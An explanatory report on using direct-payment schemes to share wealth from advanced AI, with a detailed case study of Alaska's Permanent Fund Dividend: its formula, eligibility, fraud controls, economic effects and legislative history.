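# Lessons from existing direct-payment schemes for sharing the gains from advanced AI

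## What a scheme to pay out AI wealth has to decide

Direct-payment schemes give people money, or a claim on wealth, instead of spending it on their behalf. Alaska pays its residents a yearly share of the state's oil wealth. Charities and researchers run trials of unconditional cash transfers, which come with no requirements about spending or work. Cryptocurrency projects give away newly created tokens (tradable units on a blockchain, a shared public ledger) to many accounts in free distributions called airdrops. Other governments, including Norway's, keep public wealth in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments managed for public purposes, and may or may not pay any of it to individuals.

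Politicians, researchers and AI companies now want to use similar methods to share the wealth from advanced AI. The main proposals are Anthropic's fund, the Windfall Clause, the global dividend, and OpenAI's and Senator Bernie Sanders's plans for a public fund that owns shares in AI companies.

### Labour's share of income

Most households live on wages. A country's income is split, roughly, between workers and the owners of companies, land and machines. Economists call the workers' part labour's share. When an AI system takes over a job, the money that paid the worker can go to the owners of the AI company, the data centre and the chips. Total income may rise at the same time, perhaps by a lot, but a family with few investments would get little of the increase. Direct payments are one way to give that family part of the owners' income.

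*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses a standard formula for output, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), in which K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is a number between 0 and 1. Under competition, owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive the rest. If α is 0.4, workers get 60 cents of each dollar. If AI raised α to 0.8, they would get 20 cents, and output would have to triple before their total pay returned to its old level. Governments would lose too, because they rely heavily on taxing wages, and the most they can raise that way, as a share of output, approaches zero as α approaches 1. Korinek and Lockwood add that none of this is certain, since people may still want some goods and services produced by humans.

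In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which reports this Commerce Department figure, adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The share was 58% in 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), and corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7% of income between then and late 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) compares pay with output instead of income, and that measure fell 1.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Much of the long decline came before today's AI, and economists have blamed it on older technology, globalisation and changes in market structure, so the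 49.6% is weak evidence about AI.

Economists disagree on how far the shift will go. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes an alarmed camp that expects AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, a patient camp that expects slow change over several decades, and an excited camp that expects AI to create more work than it removes. They differ over how fast AI will improve and spread through firms, and over whether new jobs will appear quickly enough. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* identifies a narrower disagreement between the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. Acemoglu assumes that AI will automate only "easy" tasks for the foreseeable future, while Korinek assumes that it will keep moving up to harder ones. Acemoglu's assumption already looks doubtful. Tawil reports that expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4,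 which OpenAI released in March 2026, with a human's on 220 professional tasks, and rated it as equal or better 83% of the time. The tasks came from a benchmark whose tasks took people seven hours on average. The patient camp's points about reliability and slow adoption are harder to test this way.

Most economists still expect outcomes near the historical trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, who on average gave a 14% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. If that happens, their median forecast is that by 2050 the richest tenth of Americans will hold 80% of national wealth, and 55% of adults will be working or looking for work, down from 62.6% in 2025. They attributed about half of that drop to AI. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect later developments in AI.

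The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, goes further and calls a large, lasting fall in labour's share highly unlikely. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), it calculates that labour's share, 57% on its measure, would have to drop to about 52% in a single year before US tax revenue fell at all, and to roughly 21% by the tenth year to keep revenue below its starting point. This is reassuring about the government's budget but much less informative about households. In ITIF's model, tax revenue would stay above its starting level even if labour's share of national income slid steadily to 40% over those ten years, a fall of three tenths.

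Many workers could also lose income without any fall in labour's share. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which workers build the AI. As AI improves, pay falls for people whose tasks it can do, such as customer service staff and routine coders. Pay rises in line with the economy for doctors, teachers and managers, and faster for the engineers who build AI. The competitive version of the model has no owners' profits to share out, and a tax on the engineers funds compensation for the losers. The case for payments therefore rests on some people losing income while total income grows, which can happen without a shift from wages to profits, the most discussed cause.

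### Four decisions

Anyone who designs a payment scheme has to decide where the money comes from, who holds it, what rule sets the yearly amount and who receives it.

The money can come from a tax, the sale of a public asset such as oil, shares that companies hand over or a government buys, or a company's promise. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum investors need to put money in, from rents, which are any return above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment while taxing rents does not, but in practice a huge profit may be only the reward for a risky bet rather than a rent. They see public shareholdings as a way around part of this difficulty, and as insurance, because the returns are likely to rise just as wages and wage taxes fall if AI transforms the economy. If AI stalls, the shares earn modest returns.

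The insurance works only if the public owns the right companies. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, warns that the gains may be spread across AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and ordinary firms that quietly automate. A levy on profits avoids having to guess which companies will gain, but companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. In Jackson and Kanik's model, when a monopolist controls AI, its early profits are too small to make up what the affected workers lose, and a profit tax is sufficient only later. A scheme that depended on AI profits alone could therefore fall short in the years when the first workers' wages fall.

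The holder of the wealth might be a government treasury, a sovereign wealth fund, a private trust, a company or the recipients themselves. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, says the founders of a US fund for AI shares would have to decide, among other things, who chooses the companies and what happens if their share prices fall. Without a fund, a legislature has to approve the payment each year through an appropriation, and the payment competes with schools and roads for public money. Some funds also need an appropriation before they can pay out their earnings.

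A payout rule sets how much may leave a fund each year. Under a 4% rule, a fund needs $2.5 trillion to pay out $100 billion. If the fund then lost 30% of its value, payments would immediately fall by the same share, to $70 billion. Taking 4% of the fund's average value over five years would slow the fall, with $94 billion paid in the first year, but payments would keep falling if the market did not recover. A fixed sum per person protects recipients for longer but can drain the fund.

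That leaves the recipients. A dividend, in the sense that matters here, is a payment to every eligible person from the income or value of an asset they own jointly, and the word "eligible" carries a good deal of weight. Designers have to decide about children, recent arrivals, citizens abroad and prisoners, and about people in other countries. Each choice changes the bottom of a simple fraction:

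payment per person = amount paid out / number of people eligible

The table applies it to $100 billion a year, with rounded populations.

| Who receives it | People | Payment from $100 billion | Cost of paying $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 270 million | $370 | $270 billion |
| All US residents | 340 million | $294 | $340 billion |
| Everyone in the world | 8.3 billion | $12 | $8.3 trillion |

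Split equally, $100 billion a year comes to less than a dollar a day for each American, or about a dollar a month for each person on Earth. It is also small compared with the shift in income that motivates the payments. Axios reports that if US workers received the same share of income as in 1980, they would earn an extra $2 trillion a year, twenty times as much. That is about $12,000 for each employed person. For a worldwide scheme, Yelizarova suggests starting with the poorest communities and including more people as the money grows. Paying only the poorest billion people would give each of them $100 a year.

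### Cash, shares and services

The same $100 billion can reach people in different forms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes universal basic income, where the government pays everyone cash, from universal basic capital, where it gives people assets such as shares, and universal basic services, where it provides necessities free.

Cash has the simplest case. If AI creates great wealth while displacing workers, cash payments would share some of that wealth. Huang and Manning note in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that many prominent people have settled on this answer. Recipients can spend the money on whatever they lack most, but they own no asset that would keep paying them if the scheme stopped. Economists also worry about the effect on work. Those in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that a basic income would lower the share of adults in the labour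 force by two percentage points. They split almost evenly on the policy, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against, while 47.9% of the general public were in favour.

A person who receives shares owns part of the source of the income. The shares may grow in value with AI, and a later government would find it harder to confiscate them than to cancel a payment. The owner also bears any losses, and can sell early at a low price unless the rules forbid it. Cash recipients could similarly give up future income by borrowing against their payments, which is why Epoch AI mentions limits on such borrowing. People can trade tokens as they do shares, but a token need not carry any claim on a company's profits. Without such a claim, its price depends entirely on what the next buyer will pay.

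With public services, the government decides what to buy. People can't sell a school place to a broker, and a clinic can treat patients without checking whether they have claimed more than one share of a national fund. But people benefit according to how much they use the service, and free buses don't help someone who needs rent money. Epoch AI describes the full version of this approach as a Nordic welfare state that also covers food and housing.

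Public ownership of shares does not determine which of these forms people get, or whether they get anything. Schena notes that income from the US government's current holdings in private companies goes back to the government, with no particular use set in advance.

### Four tests

Existing schemes have had four kinds of problems that matter for AI wealth, and each can be used to test a new proposal.

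A scheme is captured when insiders, politicians or organised groups divert its money or take control of it. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people were short of cash and new to markets, and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova traces the rise of the oligarchs to those sales. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, and she credits public education campaigns and a steadier economy.

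Identity fraud means claiming a payment as someone else, as an invented person, or more than once. For example, a man might keep collecting his dead mother's dividend. Online, it can be a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many, for instance by opening a thousand accounts before an airdrop. If false claims added 10% to the number of US recipients in the table, each payment would drop from $294 to $267. The usual defence is proof of personhood, a check that a claimant is one real human who has not claimed before. Strict checks cause wrongful exclusion, the refusal of a payment to someone entitled to it, so a low fraud rate is a sign of success only if the people entitled to the money are also getting it.

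Volatility is how far a fund's value or a payment swings from year to year. According to Schena, Alaska's dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026. Swings that large matter far more to people who have lost a good salary, the people AI payments are meant for, than to people who still have one.

A payment is politically durable if it keeps its size and terms when governments and budgets change. Alaskans have no contractual right to their dividend, and Yelizarova points out that the state can reduce or pause it in a budget crisis. To recipients, such a cut looks the same as one caused by a bad year in the markets. An averaging rule helps when share prices fall, but it does not stop a legislature from spending the money on something else.

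## Alaska's oil dividend: how it is calculated, who gets it and what it does

Alaska's dividend comes from a fund that voters created to keep politicians from spending all of the state's oil money. In 1969 the state sold drilling leases around Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast, for about $900 million, and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to save part of any later oil income. The fund would receive at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals, bonuses and related income, according to the ballot summary reproduced by Commonwealth North (2026), an Alaskan policy forum. Its managers could use this principal only for investments that earn income.

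The first deposit into the Alaska Permanent Fund was $734,000, according to the *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state-owned company that invests the money. In its audited accounts for June 2026, the Corporation valued the fund at $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each Alaskan.

The 1976 constitutional amendment sent the fund's income to the state's general budget unless a law provided otherwise. The dividend was created by an ordinary law rather than by the amendment, and legislators have paid less than that law's formula gives in every year since 2016.

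### Equal payments

Governor Jay Hammond signed the first dividend law in 1980. According to Must Read Alaska's *File now*, it gave every adult $50 for each year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050 in the first payment. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and their case reached the US Supreme Court as *Zobel v. Williams*.

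In June 1982 the Court struck down the law, eight to one, for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Alaska had argued that larger payments for longer residence would encourage people to stay and to want the fund managed well. The Court answered that paying people for years they had already lived there, as far back as 1959, could do neither. Alaska also wanted to reward residents for their past contributions to the state. The Court held that this aim was not legitimate, since the same reasoning would let a state ration its other benefits and services by length of residence. Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, would have left the matter to the state as a question of economic policy.

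Legislators had prepared an equal payment in case they lost in court, and later in 1982 the state paid $1,000 to each eligible resident, including children. Alaska still makes newcomers wait for their first dividend, but then pays them the same amount as everyone else.

### The formula

By law, the dividend calculation starts with the fund's statutory net income, which is the interest, rent and dividends the fund earns in a year, plus its profits on investments it has sold, minus losses and expenses. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Transparency in Reporting* explains that this figure excludes unrealised gains and losses, which are changes in the value of investments the fund still holds. If a share doubles in price, the gain counts only once the managers sell it.

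The law takes 21% of the total for the last five years and halves it. The state then deducts running costs and some other spending, and divides what remains among the eligible applicants:

dividend = (0.5 × 0.21 × five years' income − deductions) / eligible applicants

The formula gives Alaskans half of 21% of the fund's total income over five years. Since 21% of that total is slightly more than an average year's income, this is roughly half of what the fund earns in a typical year.

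The October 2026 payment is based on the five financial years from 2022 to 2026, each ending in June. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reported statutory net income of $4.20 billion for 2024 and $5.87 billion for 2025, and Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) gives $8.19 billion for 2026. The example below assumes a round $7.5 billion for 2022 and 2023 together, 625,000 recipients and $50 million in deductions.

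| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add five years' income | $4.20bn + $5.87bn + $8.19bn + $7.5bn | $25.76 billion |
| Take 21% | 0.21 × $25.76bn | $5.41 billion |
| Halve it | 0.5 × $5.41bn | $2.70 billion |
| Subtract deductions | $2.70bn − $0.05bn | $2.65 billion |
| Divide by recipients | $2.65bn / 625,000 | $4,240 each |

An error of $1 billion in the assumed income would change the dividend by only $168. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections* (2020) shows the same middle steps, with $4,010.1 million available after the 21% step and $2,005.0 million for dividends.

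Alaskans each received $1,200 in 2026, made up of a $1,000 dividend and $200 in energy relief (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The legislature set the dividend amount in a bill (Office of the Governor, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

While Alaska still followed the formula, the five-year total did a poor job of keeping the dividend steady, as it was meant to. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists $2,069 for 2008, $878 for 2012, $900 for 2013 and $1,884 for 2014. The fund sold investments at a loss during the financial crisis, and that bad year stayed in the total through 2013. The dividend more than doubled in 2014, largely because that year had dropped out. Investment income is a volatile base for a payment because it can fall below zero in a year when the fund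 loses only a fifth of its value. A payout based on the fund's average value, such as the 4% rule described earlier, would have moved much less.

Whoever sets the total, the state calculates each payment by dividing what is left after deductions by the number of people it expects to pay. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, the Permanent Fund Dividend Division, the state agency that pays the dividend, received $881.5 million that year. Of this, $51.6 million went to the Division's own costs, prisoners' health care, help for crime victims and replacing welfare benefits that poor families would otherwise lose by taking the dividend. After adding money left over from earlier years and setting aside small reserves, the Division divided $843.6 million by an expected 642,997 people, which came to $1,312 each. Its own costs were $8.7 million, about $14 per recipient, or 1% of the payment.

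### Who qualifies

To get the 2026 dividend, a person must have lived in Alaska for all of 2025, according to KOTZ's *Today is the last day for Alaskans to apply* (2026). Some criminal convictions and prison terms disqualify an applicant. KTOO's *2025 PFD applications are open now through March 31* (2025) explains that residents must also intend to stay indefinitely. Income and employment don't affect eligibility. Children qualify on the same terms, with an adult applying for them, so a couple with three children would have received $6,560 in 2023. Children made up a quarter of applicants that year.

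Everyone has to apply again each year between 1 January and 31 March, and the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Filing Season* (2026) warns that staff will deny late applications. In one case before the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, a woman took her form to the post office on Saturday 30 March 2024, too late for that day's postmark. The post office was closed on Sunday, the day of the deadline, so it postmarked her form on Monday, and the Division denied her application.

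It is harder to judge whether applicants are Alaska residents than whether they posted their applications on time. Applicants must report absences of more than 90 days in total. Of those who did so for the 2023 dividend, 5,347 had been away at college, 3,653 had been in the armed forces and 18 had trained or competed with a US Olympic team. The largest group, 14,466 people, gave other reasons, including business and holidays. People who live away for years may also have to show that they spent at least 30 days in Alaska over a five-year period. In one case before the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, the Permanent Fund Dividend Division credited a child with 28 days, two too few, in a calculation that left out the child's travel in 2023.

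In 2024 the state paid 624,489 people, about 84% of its population. In 1982 it paid 470,897 people, more than its estimated population of 464,300. This doesn't prove fraud, because the excess could be explained by eligible residents who were away or a population estimate from a different date. In 2024 the number of applications equalled 90% of the population. Many of those who didn't apply were newcomers or had their legal home in another state, but others were probably eligible and missed the deadline or never tried. In its annual report, the Division counts the people it refused but doesn't estimate how many eligible people missed out in these ways.

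Eligible people don't always receive the whole dividend. Government agencies can seize all of it to recover a debt, and other creditors can take up to 80%. In 2023 they took $40.8 million, about 5% of the total, including $7.6 million for child support. The federal government taxes the whole dividend as income, including any part that creditors take, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Tax Information*.

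### Mistakes and fraud

The Division's software flags about a quarter of applications for staff to examine, usually because of a question about residence. The figures for 2023 were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 674,728 |
| Reviewed by staff | 181,499 |
| Approved after review | 136,266 |
| Denied after review | 23,388 |
| Informal appeals decided | 2,944 |
| Appeals won by the applicant | 1,616 |
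| Fraud tips received | 420 |
| Tips on which investigators found fraud | 155 |
| Convictions | 28 |

Applicants won 55% of informal appeals, down from 71% in 2021. The share of all denials that are mistakes is probably lower. An appeal costs $25 unless the applicant qualifies for a low-income waiver, so people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some may win only because they send documents they had left out. Still, successful appeals were equal to about 7% of the denials in 2023, and some people who didn't appeal would presumably have won too.

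Investigators found about one case of fraud for every 4,350 applications. That rate is very low, but it leaves out undetected fraud. The Division also audited 869 applications with an out-of-state postmark or a change of address that didn't match its records, and denied 57% of them. Those applications were already suspicious, so their denial rate is a poor guide to the rest, and applicants who fail to report an absence aren't necessarily lying. Only a thorough check of a random sample would give a good estimate of how many ineligible people are paid.

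Fraud investigations can also harm honest applicants by delaying their dividends. According to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Report Fraud*, once a case goes to the state's criminal investigators, the Division makes no decision on that person's current or later applications until they finish. Investigators cleared 265 of the 420 tips in 2023. To limit the harm, they open an investigation only when a second source supports the tip.

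Most of these checks test whether a real person lives in Alaska, which is a different problem from identity fraud. Townhall's *Pennsylvania Man Who Never Visited Alaska Tried to Steal Alaskans' Dividend Checks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a court sentenced Adepoju Babatunde Salako of Philadelphia to a year and a half in prison for wire fraud. According to the prosecutors' account in Alaska Native News' *Pennsylvania man pleads guilty, receives prison time for 2022 PFD fraud scheme*, Salako obtained the personal details of seven Alaskans in early 2022 and took over their accounts on myAlaska, the website where residents apply. He directed the state's messages to new email accounts and the payments to bank accounts he controlled. He used a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, to make six of the applications seem to come from Alaska, but the seventh came from an internet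 address in Philadelphia.

The state denied all seven applications, which would have brought Salako $22,988. A rule of one payment per person would not have stopped him, because each application was in the name of a different, real Alaskan. To catch the fraud, the state had to notice that someone else had taken over the accounts. It had time to check because dividends go out six months after the application deadline. Pandemic relief programmes had to pay much faster, and identity thieves took billions from US jobless benefits alone. In a related Colorado case over COVID relief money, Salako received a longer sentence of six and a half years and was ordered to repay $2.5 million.

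### Effects on work, poverty, spending and crime

Economists have used the dividend to study what happens when everyone in a place gets cash. Their main difficulty is that they cannot observe Alaska without the dividend. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu used a method called synthetic control. They took a weighted average of other states, chose the weights so that it resembled Alaska before 1982, and compared it with Alaska afterwards. If the dividend had led people to stop working, employment in Alaska should have fallen below the weighted average.

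Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people wanted to work less, but that this was offset by Alaskans spending their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Industries that sell mainly outside the state do seem to have lost some employment, which is consistent with this explanation, though the evidence for this is weaker. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, shortly before the first dividend, which could have encouraged work and hidden a small fall caused by the dividend.

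A later study, *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023), used year-to-year changes in the size of the dividend instead of comparing Alaska with other states. It found that after a large payment employers wanted more labour but workers supplied less. On balance, an extra $1,000 per person shrank the labour market by about 0.8% over a year. A comparison between states could easily miss a change of that size, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. Together, the two results make a large drop in employment unlikely at this level of payment.

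Matthew Berman estimates in *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018) that the dividend cut the poverty rate among rural Alaska Natives from about 28% to 22%, although the effect had weakened over time. He used census data to calculate household incomes with and without the dividend. He corrected the official figures because the Census Bureau doesn't ask about the income of children under 15 and so misses their dividends. The calculation assumes that people would have earned the same amount without the dividend, which the employment studies suggest is roughly right.

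Families use the money in different ways. Fortune (2025) reports that some households spend it on new tires or a winter holiday, while for others, who face high prices for groceries, fuel and internet service, it is a vital supplement. In *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018), Lorenz Kueng studied the timing of this spending with transaction records from users of a personal finance website. Alaskans spent an average of 25 cents of each dollar on services and non-durable goods within three months, although standard economic theory predicts that the dividend's arrival should hardly change their spending, because they know it is coming. Households with high incomes and plenty of savings spent more than 50 cents.

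Kueng's figures count against the common expectation that poorer recipients are the quickest to spend the money. He argues that a rich household loses almost nothing by timing its spending badly, because the dividend is such a small part of its income, while a poorer household has more reason to plan. However, his figures leave out durable goods such as cars, and people who sign up to a finance website may not be typical.

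Police records give some support to another common worry, that cash payments increase substance abuse. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020) examined daily incidents in Anchorage around the payment dates. Reports of substance abuse rose by 14% the day after the payment and by 10% over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8% and violent crime did not change. Over a full year the differences were small, and the extra cost of crime was a tiny fraction of the money paid out. Since the increase follows a single large payment, monthly instalments might reduce it, but Alaska has not tested this because it has always paid its dividend once a year.

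### Payments large enough to live on

The federal poverty guideline for one person in Alaska is about $20,000 a year. The 2026 payment is 6% of that, and the record payment, $3,284 in 2022, was 16%. *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) quotes an Anchorage financial adviser who recommended dividing this year's money into equal thirds for spending, saving and splurging. That is sensible advice for a bonus, but hardly anyone could follow it with their only income.

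Hardly anyone can give up a job for $1,200. Many people could for $20,000, and Alaska has never paid enough to show how they would respond, so its employment results don't carry over. Scaling up the estimate by Bibler and colleagues in proportion to the payment would give a contraction of 16%, but there is no good reason to expect the effect to be proportional. Many workers might change nothing until the payment covered their rent and food, and then leave work altogether. Others would keep working because they like their jobs or want more than the minimum.

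The boost to local employers might not carry over to a national scheme. Alaska's fund invests around the world, so the dividend brings outside money into the state's shops without a tax on their customers. A payment funded by taxing Americans would raise some people's spending but reduce that of others. If the money came from shares in US companies, much of it would otherwise have gone to other American shareholders, although they would probably have spent less of it than the recipients.

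Most people in the studies also kept their wages. The dividend fell by 60% between 2022 and 2023, which cost each recipient $1,972. For someone who had lost a job to AI and lived on a $20,000 payment, the same percentage cut would leave $8,000.

Alaska's low rate of detected fraud was also recorded with small payments. Seven stolen dividends were worth $22,988 in the year with the highest dividend on record, while seven stolen payments of $20,000 would be worth $140,000 a year until someone noticed. Larger payments would also make wrongful exclusions much more serious, since someone who missed the postmark deadline could lose the money they live on for a year.

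Even Alaska's fund is too small for payments of that size. Paying $20,000 to 625,000 people would cost $12.5 billion a year, or nearly 14% of the fund's value. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year and none of that went to the state budget, each person would get about $5,900. A U.S. fund with as much money per resident as Alaska's would need about $42 trillion.

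## How Alaska's legislature took control of the dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the savings in the Permanent Fund but not the dividend. This made little difference for the first 34 payments, because legislators approved the full amount every year. In 2016 the governor cut the payment in half, and since then Alaskans have received whatever amount the legislature and the governor agreed on.

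### Two accounts

The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC) keeps the fund's money in two accounts. The principal holds the oil revenue that the constitution requires the state to save, plus extra deposits legislators have made. Spending any of it would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of each legislative chamber and then a majority of voters. The earnings reserve holds the fund's income, such as profits from selling shares and rent from buildings, and a simple majority of legislators can spend it on anything.

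In its accounts for June 2026, APFC (2026) divided the fund's $91.9 billion as follows:

| | Principal | Earnings reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits and realised earnings | $59.4 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Unrealised gains | $14.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Total | $73.8 billion | $18.1 billion |
| Needed to spend it | Constitutional amendment | Simple majority |

The dividend comes out of the reserve, which is about a fifth of the fund. Legislators could therefore spend the dividend money on something else without touching the savings that voters protected in 1976.

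The reserve could also run out. The state's yearly withdrawal comes only from this reserve, and APFC warns that if it emptied, Alaska could lack the money for both dividends and services, even with tens of billions of dollars in the principal. At the end of July 2026, APFC's *Committed to Alaskans* listed $5.7 billion in uncommitted earnings, enough for less than a year and a half of withdrawals.

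Even the principal is only partly protected, because the constitution covers its dollar amount but not its purchasing power. To make up for inflation, legislators are supposed to move money from the reserve into the principal each year, but this takes an appropriation, and they didn't approve one for the 2026 financial year. APFC put the missing transfer at about $1.5 billion. The principal's deposits, which APFC reported as $58.9 billion in June 2025, grew by only half a billion dollars, roughly the amount of new oil royalties. By the end of July 2026 the fund had set aside $1.7 billion for protection against inflation. The money that wasn't transferred stays in the reserve and keeps earning, but a simple majority of legislators can spend it.

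### The 1999 vote and the 2016 veto

Public opinion long protected the reserve better than the law did. In September 1999, after a slump in oil prices, the state asked voters whether it should use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, but only once it had paid dividends and protected the fund from inflation. About 83% voted no. The vote was advisory, but politicians mostly left the earnings alone for nearly two decades.

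Oil prices collapsed again in 2014 and 2015, leaving the state with a deficit of several billion dollars. In May 2016 legislators still approved $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker then used his power to reduce individual budget items to cut the sum to $695.65 million. Overriding him would have required the votes of three-quarters of legislators, who met in July but didn't hold a vote. Alaskans received $1,022 each. Lester (2025), in *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*, puts the amount under the formula at $2,052.

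Walker called the cut the most difficult decision he had made as governor and said it was necessary to preserve future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). The cut did not pay for any services that year. Angela Rodell, who ran APFC when the cut was made, recalled at a 2026 forum that the state left the money in the fund and never told Alaskans what it was for (summarised in Johnston, 2026, *Revisiting The Permanent Fund Compact*).

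### *Wielechowski v. State*

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, sued to restore the money. Their case depended on how two parts of the state constitution interact. One bans dedicated revenue, which is income reserved in advance for a particular purpose, because the framers wanted every programme to compete for money each year on its merits. The other, the 1976 amendment, makes an exception so that oil revenue can go into the fund, and sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

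The three men argued that this phrase let legislators dedicate the income by passing an ordinary law, and that the dividend law had done so. The money would then go to dividends automatically, with no yearly appropriation for a governor to veto. They had some good evidence. In 1976 the chairs of two House committees had written that the phrase was meant to give future legislatures "maximum flexibility" in using the earnings, and named a dividend as one possible use. The state replied that the exception covered money going into the fund, not money coming out.

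In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court sided with the state in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. The justices read the phrase as permission to keep the income outside the general budget, which legislators had done by creating the earnings reserve. They found almost no discussion of dedicating the income in the records of the 1976 debate, and nothing in the ballot summary or press coverage to tell voters that they were allowing it. They reasoned that such a large change would have caused some public argument. Legislators had also approved the dividend transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid violating the ban. The justices declined to consider whether the dividend was good policy.

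The formula stayed in the law, but nobody could enforce it. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes the losing side's warning that a governor could now ignore the requirement to pay dividends and that "The Legislature can do the same thing." Legislators had already done so two months before the ruling, when they approved a 2017 dividend of $1,100, again well below the formula amount.

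### The 2018 law and the payments since

In 2018 legislators passed a law letting the state withdraw a fixed percentage of the fund's average value each year. The rate was 5.25% for the first three years and has been 5% since. The average covers five years and leaves out the most recent one, so that the state knows the amount well ahead:

yearly draw = 0.05 × average value of the fund over five years

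The draw for the 2027 financial year is $4.0 billion, which implies an average fund value of $80 billion. Because the fund has grown, the draw is only about 4.4% of its value in June 2026. APFC said in a January 2026 press release that the draw provides more than 60% of Alaska's unrestricted general fund revenue, the money legislators can spend as they choose. That figure covers the whole draw, including the part the state pays out as dividends.

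The law set the size of the draw but not how to divide it between dividends and services, and it left the old dividend formula in place. It also made cutting the dividend more tempting, because each dollar cut now went to the budget, whereas the money from Walker's veto had stayed in the fund.

The payments below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's records and the state's 2026 announcement.

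| Year | Payment | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | After Walker's veto; formula gave $2,052 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Below the formula |
| 2018 | $1,600 | Below the formula |
| 2019 | $1,606 | Formula would have given about $2,910 |
| 2020 | $992 | Below the formula |
| 2021 | $1,114 | Below the formula |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Includes $662 in energy relief |
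| 2023 | $1,312 | Below the formula |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 in energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Below the formula |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 in energy relief; formula would have given about $3,900 |

The 2019 estimate comes from *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026). The 2026 estimate comes from *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026) and is slightly lower than the $4,240 in the earlier worked example. By either estimate, Alaskans received less than a third of what the formula would have given them. Brad Keithley, who argues for larger dividends in his newsletter, estimates the total difference for 2026 at $1.8 billion.

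The five-year average has steadied the draw but not the dividend, which depends on the rest of the budget. Between 2021 and 2022 the dividend almost tripled, while the draw grew by about a tenth. Oil prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, so legislators had more money to spend, and 2022 was also an election year. They cut the dividend sharply the next year.

The 5% limit does not bind future legislatures either. A simple majority can still spend the reserve, as APFC's board chair, Jason Brune, points out in APFC (2025). The draw may also be too high. The fund has to earn 5% a year plus inflation to sustain it, but on average it fell short over the law's first five years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. Returns have since improved, to 9.35% in 2025 and 12.42% in 2026.

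### Does the dividend protect the fund?

Supporters of the dividend have long argued that it gives voters a reason to guard the fund, because people who expect a payment each October will notice if politicians start to spend the fund. At the 2026 forum, Will Stapp, a Republican state representative, said the dividend acts as a spending cap in practice, since legislators must defend any new programme against the cash voters could have had instead. He also thinks the dividend has lasted because most Alaskans see it as their personal share of minerals they own together.

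The 1999 vote is good evidence for this view. Voters turned down a plan that promised to pay their dividends first, presumably because they didn't trust the promise or wanted the fund left alone. But other states have kept their funds without paying anyone a dividend. Rodell cites New Mexico, Wyoming and Texas, whose school fund holds more than $65 billion. All three keep their money in a single account, and she blames Alaska's separate earnings reserve for making the yearly fight possible.

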